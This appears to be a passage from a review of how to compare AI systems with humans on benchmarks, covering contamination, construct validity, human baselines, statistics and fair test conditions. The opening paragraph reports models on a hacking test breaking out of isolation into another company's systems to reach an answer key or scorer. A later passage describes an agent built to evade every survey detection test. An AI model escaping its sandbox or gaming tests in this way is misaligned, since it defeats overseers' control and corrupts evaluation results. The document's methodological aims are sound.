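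Jilk's ban on online materials should block the acquired route if it holds. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether they were after an answer key or the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues take the incident as proof that isolation can fail, but don't use it to estimate how often that happens.

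Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. An auditor can check who had access to the questions, whether the answer key is right and whether the reported score matches the records. But no auditor can confirm that a question is absent from training data that the developer won't disclose. In such cases, Angulo and colleagues recommend writing "unknown" in the report. They examined 38 documents that reported test results and found that only 5 percent fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none dealt with all five routes. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

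*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 could no longer clearly separate the best models. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones. This is weak evidence about whether keeping questions private prevents contamination, since only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and top scores can also bunch together when the models have all become good at the task.

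### Covering an ability

No single question can represent an ability. The garage-door question tests whether someone can suggest explanations, but it also requires reading and a little knowledge of houses. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with several tasks that differ in structure, format and difficulty. A challenger testing the same ability could add a picture of a wet floor under a dry ceiling, a multiple-choice question about a late train, and a longer puzzle that reveals one clue at a time. If a system did well only on the multiple-choice question, the format would be a likely reason.

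Multiple-choice questions need particular care, because models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3 percent of the time from the options alone, where guessing would give 25 percent. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could often answer this way, and it scored 20.4 percent on the rest. GPT-5.6, a stronger model, still got 51.5 percent of the remaining questions right from the options alone. Models may know enough law to recognize an option that sounds like a real rule. The problem disappeared in another law test whose options only referred to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii".

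Experimenters can check statistically whether a group of tasks measures one ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard requirements. Scores on tasks meant to measure the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). If the garage-door scores were more closely related to spelling scores than to scores on the wet-floor picture, the challenger would have reason to doubt that the garage-door and wet-floor tasks measure the same ability.

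Existing benchmarks can fail this check badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 of them, including several meant to measure bias against particular groups of people. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The scores apparently depended more on the choice of benchmark than on bias against a particular group.

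### Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks

The largest review of these problems, by Bean and colleagues, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A search of the titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks left 2,189. The AI model GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each remaining paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions.

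Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined the ability or quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 percent took their questions only from material that was easy to obtain. Sixteen percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 32.4 percent compared the results with a human baseline.

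Questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers.

The review's eight recommendations are that benchmark designers define what they are measuring, keep other demands out of the task, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyze errors and justify the claim that the test is valid. Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but advise measuring separately how much each problem depends on reading and on reasoning. They note that models did significantly worse on a new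 set of similar problems, which suggests contamination. A GSM8K score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general than of ability in school mathematics.

The percentages describe what authors reported, and a test may be good even if the paper doesn't justify it. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and everything since 2024.

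### Whose language and culture

Every question requires some background knowledge. The garage-door question is easier for someone who has lived in a house with a garage than for someone who has always lived in apartments. Jilk tries to rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone in the chosen population shares. If the population is too broad, few questions will be viable, if only because people don't share a first language. If it is too narrow, local knowledge will be mistaken for common sense. As a compromise, Jilk chooses people who share a first language, with the option of limiting the sample to one country. The graders come from the same population.

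A question can still have a high average score when one cultural group does poorly on it. Suppose that three quarters of the sample grew up in suburbs and average 90 percent on a question, while the rest grew up in city apartments and average 50. The overall average is 80, so the question is viable. A challenger could find the gap by comparing groups within the sample, without waiting for a critic to contest the question.

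Jilk sees little need to test in several languages, since many people speak only one. That is reasonable for a comparison with one typical person, but it limits how far the result applies. Of the 60 machine benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 44 were only in English. English also dominates the training data of many models, so an English test may show them at their best.

Translating the questions only partly solves the problem. A translated question may be harder or easier than the original, and it may depend on a custom that the new readers don't share. A Spanish version of the garage-door question would need its own screening with Spanish speakers, its own graders and its own human baseline.

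## Measuring human performance

Measuring how well people do on a test is itself an experiment, but AI researchers have often treated it as an afterthought. Cowley and colleagues examined one claim that an image classifier had beaten people and traced it to a study with a single human annotator. They also looked at SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models had overtaken the reported human score. Some of the papers behind that score didn't say how many people had taken the test, how much their results varied or how the researchers had recruited them.

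### Cowley's framework and Wei's checklist

Cowley and colleagues' framework has three principles. Researchers should allow for the differences between human and machine cognition, give people and machines the same questions or closely matched ones, and follow normal practice in psychology, including a pilot study and ethics review.

They tried the framework on a test of learning from a single example. Participants saw five examples from each of five classes of object, then one example of a new class, and then sorted six more objects into classes. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so nobody had an advantage from past experience. Blurred reminders of each class stayed on the screen so that the test wouldn't become a memory test.

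On the easy trials, people were right 94.6 percent of the time for the classes with five examples and 95.8 percent for the new class. A neural network was right 92.7 percent of the time for the classes with five examples and 54.4 percent for the new class. On the hard trials, the network was more accurate than people on the classes with five examples, at 79.6 percent compared with 71.9 percent. A single overall score would have hidden both the network's weakness with the new class and its advantage on the hard trials.

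Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turned such advice into a checklist for designing, running and reporting a human baseline. They based it on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation, then used it to review 115 human baselines for general-purpose AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and machines. Romero and colleagues drew their points about small samples and missing statements of uncertainty from this review.

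Cowley and colleagues offer broad principles and one worked example. Wei and colleagues add a checklist for any study and evidence that the problems are widespread. But a failed item doesn't show how much the flaw changed the score, because a team that forgets to describe its recruitment may still have recruited well.

### Who takes part

A researcher first has to decide which people the baseline should represent. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), citing Wei and colleagues, point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies' reports on their models may describe a score as "above human average" without defining the humans. Burnell and colleagues specify adults with an upper secondary education. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions about when to break a rule, uses a narrower population of people aged 23 or older with work experience, excluding students and full-time homemakers.

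Most researchers recruit through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people complete studies for pay. These sites supply hundreds of participants quickly, but only people who sign up for such work. Members of the research team shouldn't take part, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. For its human baseline, *GAIN* also excluded the people who had checked the test's quality.

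Some researchers save money by borrowing human scores from earlier studies. *CogArena* (2026), a set of interactive psychological experiments for AI agents, took 24 of its 31 human baselines for one level of scoring from the original participants' data. But the tasks weren't identical to the originals. The pictures in its visual recognition task, for example, are probably easier than the original study's photographs, so people would probably score higher on them than the borrowed baseline. An agent could therefore match the baseline but still do worse than people would on the same pictures.

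### How many people

The standard error of an average measures how much the average would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people. If 30 people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√30, or about 3.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 7.5 points on either side of the average.

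Suppose those 30 people average 75 and a system scores 80. The gap could be due to chance, because if the whole population averaged 80, a sample of 30 would miss that figure by 5 points or more nearly one time in five. Halving the standard error would take 120 people. The system's score is also uncertain, because it might have scored higher or lower on a different set of questions.

When researchers estimate the uncertainty in a human average, they should use the number of people as the sample size, not the number of answers. Thirty people who answer 100 questions each produce 3,000 answers, but one careless person affects 100 of them. Cowley and colleagues report an interval of 94.3 to 94.8 percent for one of their human averages, from 134 participants. That is about the width one would expect from treating every answer as independent. If they calculated it that way, the interval understates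 how much the average would change with a new group of people.

A large sample doesn't guarantee a precise baseline. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles of the original ARC, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. People solved an average of 64.2 percent of the puzzles in the evaluation set, but the estimated range for the true average was 55.9 to 68.9 percent.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many questions a study needs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this using results from an earlier study, in which people scored 80.6 percent, an AI system 87.7 percent and the two together 89.3 percent. It found that 250 questions were enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting the 7-point gap between people and the AI, but that detecting the gap of less than 2 points between the AI and the combination took 1,500.

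A study can fail to find a gap between human and machine performance even when one exists. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), people solved 52.9 percent of a set of Japanese riddles, with a 95 percent interval of 46.6 to 59.2. GPT-5's score fell inside that interval, but the paper warns against reading this as statistical equivalence. A smaller human sample would have given a wider interval, and more models would have appeared to match people only because the study was less precise. To claim a match, a researcher needs to state beforehand how small a gap would be negligible, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

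### Skill, practice and pay

Researchers need to check qualifications when they compare a system with experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, recruited people with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience. It also required at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming in Python, and checked résumés. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of the results of scientific experiments, matched each expert to questions in their own field, so that a chemist's answers would not count as expert performance in biology.

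Practice can affect the result as much as qualifications can. Cowley and colleagues wanted newcomers, so they excluded anyone who had done one of their laboratory's tasks before. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, aimed for a strong human comparison by paying 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review before they started. Either choice is reasonable, but a score from people who have just studied the field is a poor guide to how an ordinary specialist would do without that preparation.

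Pay affects effort as well as fairness. Cowley and colleagues aimed for roughly $15 an hour, but Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so they set the rate based on how fast people worked in the pilot study. Paying by the task encourages people to rush. A bonus for correct answers would encourage them to try harder, but might also encourage them to look the answers up. The *ABC-Bench* experts received $200 for each task they finished within the five-hour limit, or at least $40 an hour.

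### Attention checks, exclusions and reporting

People taking part online may be watching television at the same time, so studies can include attention checks, which are questions that anyone who is reading will get right. *GAIN* inserted dummy scenarios that told people which answer to pick, and discarded all the answers of anyone who picked another.

Excluding participants can raise the human score. Suppose that 50 of 60 participants average 80 points and the other ten average 30. Removing the ten raises the overall average from about 72 to 80. The higher figure is a better estimate of what people can do if those ten were clicking at random, but it exaggerates human ability if they were trying and found the test hard. Researchers should therefore set the exclusion rules before seeing the scores, and should never exclude someone just for doing badly.

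*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) clearly reports its exclusions. The researchers removed 39 people from a study with 480 native speakers of 12 languages for leaving answers incomplete, failing attention checks, or responding in under a second or over a minute. They recruited replacements so that each language still had 40 people.

Studies of people usually need approval from an ethics board, even when they only measure puzzle scores. Cowley and colleagues also advise telling participants that they are in a research study, giving them someone to contact, and letting them withdraw without penalty.

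The published report should let readers check all of this. McCaslin and colleagues, whose standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, ask companies to describe the human sample, how they recruited it, how they got people to perform, the scores, and how the human test differed from the machine's. A company without a human baseline should explain why. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) reproduces a checklist for authors in language technology that also covers the full text of the instructions and whether the pay was adequate for where the participants live.

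Practice in a neighboring field suggests that such lists are necessary. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers in which people judge long machine-written texts. Fifteen percent didn't report the sample size, 23 percent didn't report the number of judges, and none had calculated beforehand how large a sample it needed.

### Participants who use AI

Since about 2023, researchers who recruit participants online have had to consider whether some of them are using AI to answer. If they are, the study is partly comparing the machine with itself. For example, if people average 75 on their own and the AI system scores 95, the measured human average rises to 77 when 10 percent of participants paste the questions into the system, and to 83 when 40 percent do.

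How often participants use AI to answer depends heavily on the website used to recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute opinion survey about drones in mid-2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They flagged 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in text from elsewhere or admitting they used AI. The samples are small, and nobody knows for certain which answers AI wrote.

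Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for a more extreme case, in which an AI agent completes the whole study. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16 percent of these people failed them. The five best tests included typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and questions that a machine can answer but most people can't. In person, 2.4 percent of people failed at least one of the five. Online, the rate was 6 percent on Prolific, between about 9 and 20 percent on five other services, and 41 percent among Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the company CloudResearch.

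Prolific did fairly well in both studies, but neither figure is a complete count. Zhang and colleagues' tests may miss people who write their own answers with some help from a chatbot. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45 percent of people in one Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is closer to an upper limit on chatbot use, since people also copy and paste for other reasons.

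Screening for AI use can remove a large share of the human participants in a human–machine comparison. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) recruited 120 people on Prolific and kept only 75 after this screening.

Simple countermeasures against AI use are of limited help. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none of the 50 participants, but they had suspected only four people in the comparison group. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but it remained at 27.5 percent or more, and 29.4 percent of the responses were poor, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. Ordinary attention checks are also unreliable. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed them to catch careless people, and a language model reads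 instructions carefully.

An agent can also evade detection. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that evaded every test it attempted, although it cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. *ABC-Bench* used software to take screenshots as experts worked, and compared their answers with those of AI models. For short tests, the surest solution is to bring people into a room without their phones.

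### Average, expert or crowd

Even a flawless sample doesn't produce a single human score. If seven people score 40, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95, their mean is about 76 and their median, the middle score, is 80. A system that scores 78 is above the mean but below the median, because the one score of 40 pulls the mean down.

The way researchers combine people's answers can affect whether a machine outperforms them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports how accurately members of the public predicted future events, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Taking the mean of everyone's forecasts for each event gave a score of 0.1586, and taking the median gave 0.1450. A system that scored 0.150 would therefore beat the public's mean forecast but lose to its median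 forecast.

The result of a comparison also depends on which people are tested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model did better than the public but worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters too. It claimed parity rather than a lead because many of the confidence intervals overlap.

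Comparisons with the best people need particular care because the best score in a group rises with the number of people who try. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two attempts will be about 6 points above average, and the best of ten about 15. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task, out of at least two, while *ABC-Bench* uses the experts' average. A system that falls short of the first kind of baseline might still beat the second. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test, GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, just above the human average of 1.43 but well below the best player's 1.80. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 2.14, higher than any of the players.

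*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people at listing ten words as different in meaning as possible. Several models beat the human average, but none released by June 2025 beat the average of the top half of people. The second comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the top half by their scores on the same test, which selects for luck as well as creativity. They made no such selection among each model's lists, and averaged them all.

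*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares the best 5 percent of ideas from teams of models with the best 5 percent from human teams. On practical problems, the models' best ideas scored 0.53 on average, against 0.37 for the human teams' best. The tasks and scoring differed from those behind the earlier result, so this doesn't overturn it, but it weakens any general claim that the most creative people remain ahead.

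A group vote sets a higher bar still. Suppose that five people each have an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- All five are right 32.8 percent of the time (0.8⁵).
- Exactly four are right 41.0 percent of the time (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2).
- Exactly three are right 20.5 percent of the time (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²).

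These add up to about 94 percent. A system that scores 87 percent therefore scores higher than each of the five people but lower than their vote.

Shared mistakes make voting less effective. If five people who each average 80 percent all fall for the same trick on 10 percent of the questions and err independently on the rest, they will get about 89 percent by voting. On a question that most people get wrong, voting makes things worse. If each of the five has only a 40 percent chance of answering correctly, the majority is right about 32 percent of the time.

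A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier announcement objected that it compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd. The objection is fair if the question is whether the model forecasts as well as a single expert, but someone deciding whether to replace a panel of experts would want the comparison with the crowd. Researchers can easily report both comparisons, along with the spread of individual scores.

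### When people disagree

All of these summaries depend on each question having a right answer. For questions about humor, morality or tone, Ying and colleagues argue that researchers should stop scoring against a single key and compare a machine with the full range of human judgments. Many benchmark makers ask several people and keep only the most popular answer. If 60 percent of people find a remark supportive and 40 percent don't, the key records only "supportive", and a machine that gives that answer with certainty gets full marks.

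In their study of nine benchmarks, Ying and colleagues replaced multiple choice with sliders from 0 to 100, and asked people separately how confident they were. Many ratings fell in the middle of the scale, even though the official labels sit at the ends, and people often gave these ratings with high confidence. Many people thought the remark that scored 69.4 for supportiveness was somewhat supportive, so confusion doesn't fully explain its score.

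On some items about irony and imaginary worlds, people split into two groups at opposite ends of the scale, each sure of its answer, so an average misrepresents them. If half the participants rate a joke 0 for irony and half rate it 100, the average is 50, the same as if everyone had rated it 50. A machine that answers 50 matches the average in both cases but answers as people do only in the second.

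Ying and colleagues recommend collecting many answers from the machine and comparing their distribution with that of human answers. They also want to know whether a machine can represent particular kinds of people consistently. Someone who judges actions purely by their consequences tends to do so from one question to the next. A machine that imitates the population by picking a random opinion each time would lack this consistency.

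Ying and colleagues' own data include only about ten ratings per item (2,685 ratings of 270 items). If seven out of ten people agree with a label, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 89 percent. Ten ratings can flag a label that looks wrong, but describing how a population divides would take many more, and Ying and colleagues concede that ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A wide spread may also mean only that the question was badly worded.

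The case for graded judgments is strong for questions with no correct answer, and much weaker for other questions. Ying and colleagues accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive in mathematics or programming. If 30 percent of people think that 7 × 8 is 54, a researcher studying human error should record that, but a calculator shouldn't lose points for always answering 56.

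## Giving people and machines the same test

Even a good human baseline is misleading if the people had practice and the machine had none, or if the machine could reread a question that the people saw for only a second. Firestone calls for "species-fair" tests to prevent such mismatches, drawing on the study of infants and animals. A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers and never talks may be unable to learn language, or may just have the wrong vocal tract for speech. To find out which, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made an inability to learn language the more likely explanation.

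Firestone wants researchers to take the same care before they conclude from a machine's failure that it lacks an ability. A small child has a human brain but would almost certainly score low for behavior on Brain-Score, which rates vision systems by how closely they resemble people.

### Three ways to equalize the conditions

Firestone suggests limiting the machine, limiting the person, or adapting the task to each. The examples involve image classifiers of the 2010s, programs trained to give a picture one label from a fixed set. Today's models are far more capable, but the reasoning still applies.

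Researchers found that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. This may not show that machines and people process images in very different ways, as some concluded, because a classifier receives the exact values in the image file, while a person looks at a screen with imperfect eyes. Some of the changes were too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers to make their input more like a person's. To make these classifiers label a cat as a dog, the researchers had to alter the picture so much that the cat acquired doglike features. People who saw the altered picture only briefly also called it a dog.

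Limiting people's choice of labels helped to explain another strange error. Classifiers had confidently labeled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". A person would call it a pattern of bars and swirls, but the classifiers had no such label. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", people's choices matched the machine's more often than chance would predict. People could choose "crossword puzzle" as the best available label without seeing a crossword puzzle, and the machine's answer may also have meant only that this label was the closest match.

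A fair test sometimes needs different materials for different subjects. Psychologists who study how animals and people learn from rewards give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because a rat has no use for money. In image recognition, adapting the task in this way removed a well-known difference between people and machines.

### Funke and colleagues' case studies

In 2016 Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer identify the object. The share of people who identified it correctly fell by 0.71 on average between the smallest recognizable piece of a picture and a slightly smaller one, while the machines' performance on the same pieces fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the machines lacked.

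But people's answers had determined where the pictures were cut. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search using the answers of BagNet-33, a classifier. At each step they kept the smaller version that the classifier recognized best, and they stopped when it gave the correct label a probability below 0.5 for every smaller version. The probability dropped by 0.99 on average at that point, so the machine had a sharp threshold too.

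The search guarantees some drop, but even a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would have ended it. The experiment used only one classifier, and it measured the probability of a label rather than the share of people who were right. It refuted the claim that only people have a sudden threshold, though people and the classifier still needed different parts of the picture.

Another case was the task of judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on such problems, and all performed at about chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone found no unfair condition that explained this and judged the difference to be deep. Yet Funke and colleagues got high accuracy on problems from the same collection with 28,000 images, using a larger network already trained on ordinary photographs.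 Firestone mentions their solution but regards it as inefficient brute force. Funke and colleagues reply that people have a lifetime of visual experience before they see the six examples, so the numbers of examples aren't comparable. The networks may still learn this task more slowly than people, but the result disproves the broader claim that networks of this type can't learn it.

The remaining case illustrates the opposite mistake, reading too much into a success. People and a network judged whether a picture contained a closed outline. People were right 88 percent of the time and the network 99.95 percent. When the researchers changed the lines from black to white, people scored about 91 percent, but the network fell almost to chance. BagNet-33, a network that can examine only small patches and so can't follow a whole outline, scored close to 90 percent. It mostly detected the loose ends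 of short lines, which revealed that an outline was open. People and the first network had both scored high under matched conditions, but this didn't show that the network had the concept of a closed shape.

### Demands that hide an ability

An *auxiliary demand* is something a task requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Infants of six to nine months cannot talk yet, but they look toward an object when they hear its name. A test that required them to say the word would fail to show that they know it.

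In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They tested each ability in a less demanding and a more demanding way.

For grammar, the researchers used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding test, they combined a language model's predictions for each word into a probability for the whole sentence, and the model passed if the correct sentence had the higher probability. In the more demanding test, they showed the model both sentences in a prompt and asked it to answer 1 or 2 for the more grammatical one. This required the model to interpret the question and connect each sentence with its number, as well as know the grammar.

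In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Hu and Frank either compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct and tempting answers or had it write an answer.

| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
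| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is better | Yes, but not in two of the model families |
| Predicting a word | Read the probability of the right word | Ask which word comes next | Yes |
| Completing number patterns | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Have the model write the answer | Yes, except in one family |
| Resisting a tempting answer | Compare the probabilities of two answers | Have the model write the answer | The trend was not statistically significant |

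Models generally did better on the less demanding test, and the difference was usually largest for the smallest models. Hu and Frank also tested one model on two of the tasks at ten points during its training, and the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier. A researcher who used only the harder test could therefore mistake a growing ability to handle the test for a growing knowledge of grammar.

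None of these models had the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, so today's systems probably have less trouble with direct questions. Choosing an answer is also not always easier than producing one. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at writing answers than at choosing among them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

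The choice of method can reverse the result of a comparison with people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes a study in which Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. Accuracy was low and, unlike people, the models tended to answer yes. Hu and colleagues then compared the probabilities that language models assigned to pairs of sentences based on the same test sentences, and found that the models were nearly perfect on most constructions. Critics object that nobody can read such probabilities from a person, so the comparison is unfair to people. The review argues in reply that the probabilities still reveal what a model has learned about grammar.

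Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. Probabilities are good evidence of what a model has learned, but showing that it judges sentences as well as people do requires a test in which both make judgments. The probabilities also aren't available for many commercial models.

### Practice with nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", a reader has to connect "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on sentences like this. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the correct and incorrect forms of each verb. Without a phrase like "near the cabinet", the models rarely gave the wrong form of the inner verb,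 "holds", the higher probability. With such a phrase, they did worse than chance on that verb when its subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds".

The human results came from an earlier experiment with 61 Italian students, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The students received instructions and did 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions. After every trial, they saw on screen whether they had been right. The models had no instructions, practice or feedback. However, the test was harder for the students in some ways, because they saw each word for a quarter of a second and could not look back. The students were also tested in Italian, while GPT-2 was tested in English.

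Lampinen (2023) tried to give a model, Chinchilla, something like the students' preparation by showing it several example sentences before each test sentence. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that Chinchilla then did better than the students, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also went back to the human data and found that the students were close to chance on their first few encounters with the difficult structures, even after their practice trials. The claim that people could handle these structures and models couldn't was based on comparing experienced people with an unprepared model.

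Chinchilla was also newer and much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement. But size alone wasn't enough, because GPT-3, which was even larger than Chinchilla, had scored no better than chance on the same kind of sentence in a separate benchmark.

Newer models still benefit from examples. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites work by Hardt in which models given examples were almost perfect on nested sentences. In its own experiments, people and many models answered the same questions about seven difficult sentence structures. Writing out their reasoning before answering helped only the models that were already strong.

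Other errors persist when models can reason before answering. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used 360 nested sentences, some describing likely events and others unlikely events in the same grammatical form. Reasoning models were more accurate than others, but they still sometimes gave the plausible answer when the grammar required a different one. Unfamiliarity with the test does not easily explain these errors.

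An experimenter who suspects that the response format is causing errors can change it. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) did this in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, using garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. The models answered questions about the sentences, paraphrased them, and generated pictures of them. All three methods gave similar results, so the response format is unlikely to explain the models' mistakes.

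### Children and machines in one virtual world

Animal-AI is a virtual arena in which a player collects fruit while avoiding hazards. Its tasks come mostly from research on animals and include mazes, transparent barriers and rewards that roll out of sight. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 artificial agents from a 2019 competition on the same 40 tasks. Most of the agents had learned by trial and error, and their developers hadn't seen the test tasks in advance.

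The children earned 61 percent of the available points on average, and the agents 34 percent. The groups did about equally well at finding food and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did better in the other eight categories. On one task, the two best agents kept crashing into a transparent barrier in front of the fruit.

Although the arena and tasks were the same, other conditions were not. Some of the differences helped the children:

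- They had twice as long for each task. In a pilot study, five adults had failed several tasks within the agents' time limit.
- They could learn from one task to the next, which the agents couldn't do.
- They played at home without a researcher present, so a parent or older sibling may have helped.

Other differences helped the agents. They received their speed as numbers, whereas children had to read it from a display while steering with the arrow keys. This may be why the two best agents beat the average child on some tasks in which the screen periodically went dark. The researchers also excluded any player who failed two of the four easiest tasks. This removed 24 of 54 agents but only 7 of 59 children, so the remaining agents were better than a typical entry in the competition.

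Previous experience differed too. When the researchers grouped the children by their results, those who often played video games with a joystick tended to fall into a separate group. Age made no significant difference. Voudouris and colleagues didn't know what training the agents had received, so their result is weak evidence of what agents of the same type could learn.

The game could also hide the children's abilities. They did badly on two tasks where they had to move a hook to bring a reward closer, although infants can solve similar tasks with real string. In the game, players couldn't pull, and the hook was too large to see all at once. If the researchers had tested only the agents, they might have blamed the agents' failure on poor causal reasoning and missed how awkward the task was.

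### Matching the conditions one by one

Matched instructions give people and machines the same information about the goal, the scoring and what they may do, but the wording can differ. The instructions must specify which key a student should press, or whether a model should reply with a number or a sentence. Identical wording is unfair if one side is likely to misread it. A system tested on a visual illusion, for instance, might report the lines' actual lengths when the experimenter wants to know how long they look.

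Examples explain a task, but they can also give away its solution. For the test to be equal, people and models must see the same kind and number of examples. Even then, giving neither of them any examples may favor people, because an adult who has taken many tests may guess what the experimenter wants more easily than a model can. Examples that share the tested rule may instead favor the model, because it may copy the pattern. It is safer to use examples that show the format but not the rule.

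Practice is harder to match, because people can't help learning during a test. The Italian students read 540 sentences with feedback, but a model given the same sentences in separate conversations would start each one afresh. The experimenter could keep the earlier sentences and feedback in the model's prompt, or analyze only each person's first answers, as in Lampinen's reanalysis.

Giving people and machines equal time rarely means giving them the same number of seconds. A computer may react faster than any hand can move, and a slow internet connection can delay a model's response. Unless speed is part of the ability being tested, both should have enough time that more would barely improve their scores. For a model that reasons in writing, a limit on the length of that reasoning may match a person's time limit more closely than a limit in seconds would. Funke and colleagues note that showing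 people a picture for a fraction of a second has no direct equivalent in a program that processes each image in a single pass.

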